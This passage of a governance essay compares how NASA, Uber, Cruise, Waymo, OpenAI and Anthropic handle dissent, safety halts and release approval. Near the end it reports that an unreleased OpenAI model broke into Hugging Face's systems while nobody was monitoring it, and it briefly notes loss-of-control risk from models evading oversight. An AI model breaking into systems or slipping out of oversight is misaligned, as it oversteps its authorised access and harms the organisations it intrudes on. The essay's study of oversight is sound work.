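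In August 2024, reporters heard rumours of formal dissents over Starliner. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), NASA officials answered that there was no consensus yet on what to do, so there was nothing to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, then head of safety, said staff had instead discussed whether they had enough data, and most wanted more work. Because a formal dissent requires a decision, people had nothing to appeal against for weeks, even though they could see which way managers were leaning.

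Objectors got further evidence when NASA analysed more data before the final decision. The investigators wrote that it took "governance intervention" to make sure this happened. They also found that discussions improved late in the mission, after personnel changes in Boeing's team.

### The decision to bring Starliner home empty

The extra tests changed the debate over whether Starliner should bring its crew home. SpaceNews reported that engineers at NASA's White Sands Test Facility fired a thruster of the same type on the ground and reproduced the loss of power. They found that a Teflon seal had swelled in the heat and was restricting the flow of propellant. In June, Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, had said he saw no scenario in which Starliner couldn't bring the crew home. By August, he said the seal had "upped the level of discomfort".

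Engineers still could not predict how much they could use the thrusters on the way down before the thrusters lost power. Several failures during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit could have left it pointing the wrong way. NASA also had a deadline, because the next Crew Dragon needed Starliner's docking port.

At the final review on 24 August, Boeing said it would support either plan and was willing to bring a crew home on its capsule. The NASA representatives unanimously favoured returning the capsule empty, and Bill Nelson, then the Administrator, approved that plan. Norm Knight, the head of flight operations, said Wilmore and Williams fully supported the decision. NASA removed two astronauts from the next Crew Dragon flight to free seats for the pair, who came home in March 2025.

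Starliner landed safely in September 2024, but one of the thrusters on its crew capsule failed during the descent. Stich said afterward that he thought NASA had made the right decision, because it had not been confident about how the thrusters would perform.

The decision went in favour of the people who wanted more evidence, but it is harder to judge how much NASA's rules contributed. The post-Columbia system brought into the discussions officials who were responsible for judging safety and did not work for the programme. But those seeking more evidence also had advantages that Columbia's engineers had lacked. The crew could wait safely on the station, another spacecraft could collect them, and engineers could test the suspect part on the ground. If the crew had had no other way home, NASA might have overruled the same objections.

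What officials said at the time also turned out to be a poor guide to how NASA was treating dissent:

| Subject | What officials said in 2024 | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people could speak up | A member of NASA's outside safety panel said the culture appeared healthy and people were "being listened to" | Staff outside the programme felt ignored, and some stopped objecting |
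| The tone of the meetings | Stich described tense technical discussions without yelling and screaming | Several interviewees described yelling or unprofessional behaviour |
| The capsule thruster that failed on the way home | A backup meant there was no loss of performance | Losing that backup as well would have killed a crew |

Those officials may have been sincere. The safety panel saw people arguing openly and took it as a healthy sign, which it partly was, but the panel could not easily see who had given up arguing. The interviews are also biased, because people gave them knowing that the flight had gone badly, but hindsight affects accounts of yelling less than opinions about the risk.

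### When people are afraid to object

POGO found that federal employees seldom used most of the dissent channels it studied, and that many feared retaliation if they did. Former senior officials said usage was low because people felt comfortable disagreeing informally. Low usage could reflect either explanation, and many agencies did not publish usage figures.

The Starliner case suggests that some people stay silent because they think objecting is pointless. NASA forbids retribution against dissenters, but that doesn't help an employee who expects that even a fair hearing won't change anything. Hyde and colleagues describe a related pattern, in which people keep disputing a decision but nobody files a formal dissent to force a resolution. They call this the most common form of "churn". They encourage dissent, but they also count threatening to file one as churn if the threat delays a programme's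 decisions, which a nervous engineer could take as a warning.

Older training material also set a high bar. Slides from NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, as the procedure was called until 2020, told staff that a dissenting opinion was "a big deal!" and was not meant for decisions they could live with. The high bar keeps trivial disputes away from senior managers, but it also makes anyone who uses the procedure stand out.

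Anonymity would reduce the fear, and POGO recommends allowing it. But it would be hard to maintain under NASA's procedure, in which the dissenter and the other side agree on the facts and present the case together. A technical authority could raise the objection on the dissenter's behalf, but colleagues on a small team might still guess who found the problem.

In July 2025 a group of current and former NASA staff and other scientists protested against budget cuts in Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, which they called a "Formal Dissent" after the agency's procedure. The declaration also objects to any changes to technical authority made for reasons other than safety. More than half of the signatories, 156 of 287, withheld their names, according to Wattles, in *In scathing letter, NASA workers rebuke ‘rapid and wasteful changes’ at agency*. A political protest is riskier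 than a technical dispute, so this is only weak evidence about whether engineers would put their names to technical objections.

POGO cites a 2013 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that found leaders' commitment to be arguably the most important factor in whether dissent channels work. But where leaders welcome disagreement, employees can usually just speak to them. Employees most need a written procedure when their managers don't want to hear from them, which is also when they are least likely to use it.

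The STS-121 review required Scolese and O'Connor each to state a position, so neither had to volunteer an objection. They were also senior, and independent safety judgement was part of their job. A junior engineer with the same doubts would have had to start a dispute with her own managers. An organisation can rely less on people's courage if it asks named people for a recorded answer before every decision and includes some who know the evidence first-hand.

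It can also settle in advance who will decide when something goes wrong. The Spokesman-Review reports that NASA's safety panel asked about this before Starliner launched and was assured that everyone understood their responsibilities. The panel later warned that unclear roles could let decisions about risk shift to contractors. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, argued that NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked. That would have made clear who had authority over the crew's return, without anyone having to file a dissent.

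## Stopping driverless car programmes at Uber and Cruise

A driverless car is much easier to stop than a spacecraft. If a company has doubts about its fleet, it can park the cars while engineers investigate. But a halt reduces test miles and revenue, and the managers who can order one are often responsible for both. Uber took its test cars off the road only after one of them killed someone. Cruise kept its driverless taxis running for three weeks after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a street, and stopped only when California suspended its permits.

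### The crash in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) developed the company's self-driving cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cabin video to reconstruct the last seconds. These are the main events in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

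| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The sensors detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her |
| About 2 | The last moment at which a driver braking as hard as possible could have stopped in time |
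| 1.2 | The software calculated that a collision was imminent, but its design held back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, but the software did not brake hard because it could no longer prevent the crash |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

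ATG's engineers had added the one-second delay because the software raised false alarms. The delay allowed time for an alarm to clear or for the operator to take over. The engineers had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking during tests, since its radar might have interfered with ATG's. Volvo's simulations suggested that the car's standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

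People at ATG knew that pedestrians crossed in the middle of the road. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had encountered jaywalkers. ATG trained operators for this hazard using motorised dummies that stepped in front of the car, but its software could not predict it.

### Robbie Miller's e-mail

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager for Uber's self-driving trucks, e-mailed a warning about the cars to ATG's head, Eric Meyhofer, and to other executives and lawyers. According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents" because of faulty technology or poor behaviour by operators, some of whom had not been properly vetted or trained. "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles," he wrote. In February, a car had been damaged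 nearly every other day.

Miller described one car that had driven along a sidewalk for several metres. In another incident, the car avoided a crash only because the driver in the next lane swerved. He complained that senior managers left reports of such incidents unread for days or weeks. Miller had worked at Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. According to Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death*, he remarked that Waymo would have grounded its fleet for similar behaviour.

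He proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85%, which he thought would not slow development, and stopping tests after every accident. According to Packt, a technology publisher, he also proposed putting two people in every car and letting everyone on the project, from developers to operators, ground the fleet if they saw a safety problem.

The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash* cites a Daily Mail report that Miller got no reply from the executives and left Uber three days after sending the e-mail.

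Some caution about Miller's account is reasonable because, by the time the e-mail became public in December 2018, he worked for a self-driving truck company led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired. But Fortune (2018) reported that The Information, the news site that published the e-mail, had checked Miller's claims with current and former Uber employees. He also wrote the e-mail before the crash, so hindsight could not have influenced it.

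The e-mail did not predict how the software would fail in Tempe. But a second person in the car might have noticed the operator watching her phone, and a much smaller fleet would have exposed fewer people to the risk.

Uber's executives could have grounded the cars while they checked Miller's figures. Five days was a short time to examine a complaint about a whole programme, but a pause could be arranged faster, since Uber stopped all its road tests within a day of the crash. No rule made a pause the normal response to such a warning, and Miller, who ran operations for a different part of the programme, could only request a pause.

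### What the NTSB found at Uber

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that ATG contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against their inattention, and it attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture.

Until autumn 2017, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. ATG then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to the driver and used the spare staff to run more cars. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites a New York Times report that some employees had raised safety concerns about the change.

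Those employees had good reason to object. Research in aviation, air traffic control and other fields has found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. More reliable systems make the problem worse, because an operator who rarely sees a failure stops looking for one. The Tempe operator had driven the test loop 73 times. She spent nearly a third of her last trip looking down, including an unbroken 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road one lap earlier.

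ATG could have found this out, because every car had a camera pointing at the operator. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Using a phone while driving was officially a firing offence, but ATG fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the Tempe operator's videos before the crash. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that she had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017.

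The decisions to delay braking, turn off Volvo's system and remove the second operator each had a practical justification, but together they left a distracted operator as the only protection for someone in Herzberg's position. ATG had a technical safety team, but no operational safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also the safety manager. Lawrence Mulloy had a similar conflict of roles on the shuttle's boosters.

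No outside body had to approve the tests either. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test if a person was in the car, so Uber never had to explain to the state how it would keep operators attentive. The NTSB found that the state's insufficient oversight also contributed to the crash.

Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

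### What Uber changed before testing again

Uber had already taken its cars off the road when Arizona's governor suspended its testing there, eight days after the crash. In May 2018 Uber closed its Tempe site. It also commissioned an outside review from the law firm LeClairRyan, which worked with Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman.

ATG resumed road tests on 20 December 2018. Some of its new rules, as the NTSB describes them, closely matched what Miller had asked for, but an important one did not:

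| What Miller wanted | What ATG had when testing resumed |
|---|---|
| Two people in every car | Two people in every car, with the driver responsible only for watching the road and taking over |
| A fleet up to 85% smaller | Testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph |
| Better vetting and training of operators | At least 30 hours of instruction, with written and driving tests, and regular drug tests |
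| Authority for everyone on the project to ground the fleet | A right for any ATG employee to request a suspension of testing |

An employee who can ground the fleet has a veto. The cars stop first, and managers then decide whether her concern was justified. If she can only request a suspension, she has a dissent channel, and the cars may keep running while someone who may be responsible for the test schedule considers her case.

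Aurora, another self-driving company, chose the stronger rule. It says that its employees can ground the fleet over anything they consider a safety risk, and that new staff learn this on their first day. It gives them guidance on what might justify a halt but tells them to use their own judgement and err on the side of caution. The rule makes sense even if many of the alarms are false, because a false alarm wastes some testing time, while wrongly continuing can kill someone. But the rule is only useful if employees dare to use it. Aurora says they feel comfortable doing so, though this is the company's own description.

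At Uber, many employees apparently did not feel safe speaking up. After the crash, Business Insider interviewed ten current and former employees, who described a self-driving group marked by fear, retaliation and paranoia. Uber set up an anonymous reporting system and said employees were already using it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). Anonymity protects employees who report concerns, but it makes it harder for the company to ask them follow-up questions.

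Uber also created a safety department and moved operational safety and training into it, away from the teams that developed and tested the cars. NASA had made a similar separation after the Columbia disaster. Engineers turned Volvo's braking system back on, removed the one-second delay and programmed the software to account for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before impact. The result is encouraging, but engineers had designed the changes with this crash in mind, so it is weak evidence of how the car would handle a different surprise.

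In 2019 Uber followed another of LeClairRyan's recommendations and appointed an outside safety board. VentureBeat (2019) reported that the board's six members could review ATG's policies and suggest changes, so its role was only advisory.

### Safety cases

Uber also began work on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Steve Kenner, ATG's director of product safety engineering, told a federal workshop in June 2019 that the company was developing one around five principles, including that its cars should be "fail-safe" (Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*). The Star's *Uber expands self-driving safety report after NTSB slams culture* (2020) reported that Uber published a framework for such cases in August 2020 and promised to open it to peer review.

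The author of a safety case starts with a broad claim, breaks it down into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. Suppose ATG had tried to write one for its decision to use a single operator. The argument might have gone like this:

1. One operator can safely supervise a test car on public roads.
2. This is true because the operator watches the road and can react in time.
3. If the operator misses something, the car brakes by itself.

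Someone would have needed to watch a sample of the cabin videos to support the second claim, and the videos would probably have shown people using their phones. The third claim was false in the kind of emergency that killed Herzberg. ATG had the information it needed to discover both problems, but no one was responsible for putting it together.

A safety case can also help an objector. She can point to a claim that lacks evidence and ask the launch team to supply it, rather than having to prove that a car will hit someone. However, the company normally writes its own case, and an author who wants approval can choose favourable evidence or leave out an awkward claim. The case therefore needs a reviewer who is free to reject it.

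Uber's programme ended before anyone could learn much about how well its reforms worked. ATG, its self-driving unit, had expected to need until 2024 to put its full safety management system in place. In December 2020 Uber, which was losing money, agreed to sell ATG to Aurora and invest $400 million in Aurora. The sale was a commercial decision, not one ordered by a safety regulator.

### The Cruise collision

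Unlike Uber, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), carried paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi and drove off. The taxi also hit her, then stopped.

The car then pulled forward again, moving about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. According to Cruise, it did so because the software had classified the collision as a side impact, although the front of the car had hit her. She survived with serious injuries.

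Whether or not Cruise was right to describe the first impact as unavoidable, the human driver had set it in motion. The dragging was a failure of Cruise's system, because a car that has hit someone should stay where it is until somebody knows where that person is. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's handling of the information was a separate failure. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate it. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) reports that the firm's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The lawyers found that more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October.

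Cruise's staff intended to play those officials the full video. Fortune (2024) reports the firm's finding that poor internet connections prevented this in some meetings, and that Cruise sent the video to regulators in the following weeks. But nobody from Cruise said aloud in any of the meetings that the car had dragged the woman. They preferred to let the video "speak for itself". Two people who knew the video told reporters that the dragging was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024).

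Columbia's engineers had similarly buried their most important caveat on a slide. Cruise's omission is harder to excuse because its staff already knew that the car had moved after the crash, and officials needed to know this. Regulators who were unaware of the movement had no reason to ask about its cause.

Cruise showed journalists a version of the video that left out the dragging, because it was fixated on shifting the blame to the human driver.

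The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leaders and employees had not intentionally deceived regulators. It instead blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, badly coordinated internal processes and an "us versus them" attitude to government, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, the firm was working for the companies it was investigating. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. It therefore cannot show whether the parent company pressured Cruise to keep its cars running. Second, in a November 2024 settlement with the US Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal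 investigation. Its written report to the national road safety regulator had left out the dragging.

The admission makes it hard to accept that bad connections and poor coordination caused the whole failure. It doesn't show that everyone at the meetings meant to mislead officials, however, and Quinn Emanuel's evidence of confusion is detailed.

### Who stopped Cruise's cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, but Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) notes that California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates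 passenger services, also suspended Cruise.

Because the order rested on both the collision and the disclosure failure, it is impossible to know whether California would have stopped Cruise for the collision alone. The disclosure failure also made it harder for officials to trust the company's other assurances.

Once the DMV had suspended its permits, Cruise could not restart until it satisfied the department that its cars were safe. Arizona had not set up a permit system with this power before the Tempe crash. The DMV had no revenue to lose by stopping Cruise, whereas any objectors inside the company would have had to persuade executives to give up revenue.

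Two days after California acted, Cruise also paused its driverless service in the cities that the state's order did not cover. In November it took its remaining cars off the road, including those with human drivers. Cruise did use its own power to stop, but only after a regulator had intervened, and more than three weeks after many of its staff had learned about the dragging.

After the halt, Cruise put cars back on the road in several cities during 2024, with safety drivers. Its robotaxi business ended only when GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on robotaxis, announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding them. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and said it would use Cruise's technology in driver-assistance systems for its own cars.

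A safety halt normally comes with conditions for restarting, such as a software fix or a regulator's approval. GM set none because it was leaving the market. The closure was probably connected to the earlier safety halt, since Cruise had lost a year to its rivals and much of the public's trust. But it would be wrong to count the closure as a success for safety, because profitability can lead a company to drop a safe product or keep a dangerous one. The same caution applies when an AI lab withdraws a released model.

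### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published papers on how it decides that new driving software is ready. Its standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, which accepts that some risk will always remain. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company holds a readiness review before approving a deployment, then monitors whether the cars meet the metrics on which it based the approval.

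That last step could prevent the kind of drift in standards that preceded the Challenger accident. If Waymo keeps its metrics fixed, any result that falls short of them is a reason to reopen the approval, even if nobody has been hurt.

In 2025 Francesca Favaro and colleagues at Waymo published a more detailed guide, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. They treat each new version of the software as a "release candidate" and ask how much risk would remain if it went into service. Their acceptance criteria include predicted collisions, cybersecurity, obeying the rules of the road, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The paper also covers how a company organises the review and who makes the decision.

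Using several criteria makes it easier to spot a specific weakness that a good average could hide. For example, a car might rarely crash but often ignore a traffic rule. Reviewing new versions one at a time also makes it easier to say no, because the cars can usually keep running the old version if reviewers reject the new one. The company then loses an improvement rather than its whole service.

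Favaro and colleagues caution that their criteria depend on sound safety management and a suitable company culture. The criteria would have worked poorly at Uber's ATG before the Tempe crash. ATG often did not enforce its written rules on phones and drug tests, and it could easily have treated release criteria the same way.

Waymo describes itself in both papers. They are good evidence of how the company intends to make decisions, but much weaker evidence of what happens when a reviewer wants to block a release that executives are keen on. Outsiders can better judge the procedure by how the cars behave after approval.

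### Waymo's freeway recalls in 2026

Waymo's procedure faced such a test in 2026, when its cars drove into closed sections of freeway. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after more than a dozen such incidents. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that the software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures, and that cars had entered closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo paused freeway driving and planned a software update, according to Brittany Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026).

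The problem came back after the cars returned to freeways. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

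California's DMV then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Shortly afterwards, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and its remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. On the same day, it issued another recall because its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped when police gave hand signals.

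None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. Waymo also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all kinds of driving and does not measure the risk to road workers in closed lanes.

If Waymo followed its own procedure, it approved the software that sent its cars back to freeways after the June recall. That software still could not handle closed lanes reliably, which counts against the approval process. The monitoring may have worked better, since Waymo could list the incidents by date. But the cars kept using freeways through eight incidents in five weeks, and the nationwide halt came only after California's ban. Cruise had also extended a regulator's local order to the rest of the country.

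The DMV acted much earlier this time, stopping Waymo's freeway driving because of a pattern of near misses, without waiting for an injury. The halt was also narrower than the one at Cruise. Waymo could still carry passengers on other roads, which disrupted its business far less than grounding the fleet would have. A company has less reason to resist requests to stop a risky use of its product when it can stop that use alone.

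## Who recommends and who approves a release at AI labs

AI labs largely write their own rules for releasing models, in safety frameworks that they publish and can rewrite. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their approval steps in some detail. At both companies, the chief executive makes the final decision below board level, alone at OpenAI and with one other official at Anthropic.

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page updated on 2 December.

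| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | A release or other change that could plausibly take a model past a capability threshold its existing safeguards don't cover | The calendar: a report every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or risky |
| Which document carries the evidence? | A Capabilities Report, then a Safeguards Report | A Risk Report |
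| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | No separate body; in-house experts draft the report and colleagues comment |
| Who approves? | The chief executive or someone they designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What can the board do? | Review decisions and reverse them | It hears after approval, but must itself approve if the case relies heavily on risks from competitors |
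| Must anyone record or publish an override? | OpenAI records the group's advice and publishes its own reasons for releasing, but need not publish advice it rejected | There is no formal recommendation to override; colleagues' comments go to the board |
| Does it cover internal deployment? | Yes, for major new agents and for the most dangerous capabilities | Yes, for models that pose significantly greater risks than those already reported |

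### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

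The review has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and the residual risk.
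4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone they designate, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

At the fourth step, the launch team must make the group confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, or the group will not recommend release. At the fifth step, the chief executive judges whether the team has met the same requirement and may accept the remaining risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never states how confident it must be that safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

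The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any disagreement within it. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". By comparison, NASA's technical authorities get their funding and authority independently of the managers they check. OpenAI also expects the group to make its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible, but OpenAI does not also tell the group to err on the side of delay.

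Overriding the group's advice would leave some record. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also publishes its reasons for going ahead with major releases, but it could do so without mentioning that the group had advised against the release.

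Suppose the harmful requests in the earlier hypothetical, where the model refused only 60 out of 100 in one language, were about biological weapons. The gap would belong in the Safeguards Report, and the group could recommend adding a filter for that language before launch. If the tester found the gap after the group had met, OpenAI could still review it. The company has committed to reassessing safeguards when it has reasonable evidence that they are failing, and the group has a fast track for urgent cases. But the framework contains no automatic hold on the launch in the meantime.

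The board's power to reverse a decision is useful only if directors hear about a dispute in time. OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, but does not require anyone to tell the committee about the advisory group's objections before a launch. A reversal after launch would do little if OpenAI had published the model's weights.

It is also somewhat unclear which bodies now oversee safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that all three bodies had oversight responsibility for safety, but the Mission Advisory Council has no role in the April 2025 framework.

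### A second framework and an unfinished rewrite

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer framework sets a lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. If the residual risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff must write down why, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification.

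Writing down those conditions is a useful addition because an objector at OpenAI could point to the company's own condition, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to argue for a temperature limit on the night before launch.

The document adds much less on who decides, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI approves a deployment. It gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for EU purposes. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

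In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and intended to involve outside organisations. Its safety practices had come under review because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and because early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the planned change as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023.

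The break-in exposed a weakness in how reviews start. Before a release, the framework covers a model only if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk during development, so it doesn't cover a dangerous model if those forecasts are too low. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so nobody was monitoring it.

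OpenAI responded with several measures that took effect before any new framework. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Under a new rule, if its monitoring system signals that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

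That rule has a time limit and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what Columbia's engineers faced. It applies to training, testing and some internal use, but not to the decision to release a model.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it judged Astra under the old framework, paused part of the work on the model, and specified stronger safeguards in separate announcements.

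OpenAI can argue that this satisfied the framework, which does not specify where the company must set out its safeguards. But a threshold is meant to settle the requirements before the company has a particular model and launch date to protect, and OpenAI worked them out when it already had the model.

By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework, but it had published some of what one might contain. In late September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for these practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described separate safeguards for research, internal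 deployment and external deployment.

That month it also began admitting outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for dispute resolution, conversations with employees and publication. These assessors could give a second opinion on an internal objector's evidence, but the existing framework leaves approval with the chief executive.

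### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without first asking OpenAI for comment, then added a spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

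The two accounts agree, however, that senior staff in separate areas, such as biology and cybersecurity, are responsible for the risks in their own subject. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether specialists who report to one executive are still a team.

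The Next Web gives arguments for and against a central risk team. Warnings sent to such a team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers see problems earlier. But a single team could compare risks across subjects, and regulators and staff knew whose job it was to say that a model had crossed a threshold. Jain's role partly answers the case for a central team, since one person still receives all the assessments.

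The formal approval procedure did not depend on the team. Under the published framework, the Safety Advisory Group still reviews the evidence and the chief executive still decides. But the reorganisation could affect what evidence reaches the group and how willing the people who write it up are to report bad news. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also folded safety into its research organisation in July, and that the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Uber did the opposite after the Tempe crash, moving operational safety out of the teams that developed and tested its cars.

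The timing of the change proves little, though it looks bad coming weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, with the new arrangement in place, OpenAI still slowed its work on Astra, which is some evidence that someone could still stop a model. It doesn't show what would happen if the safety leaders wanted a delay and the chief executive did not.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic conducts its main review on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The company also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before. It gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis of a significantly riskier internal model.

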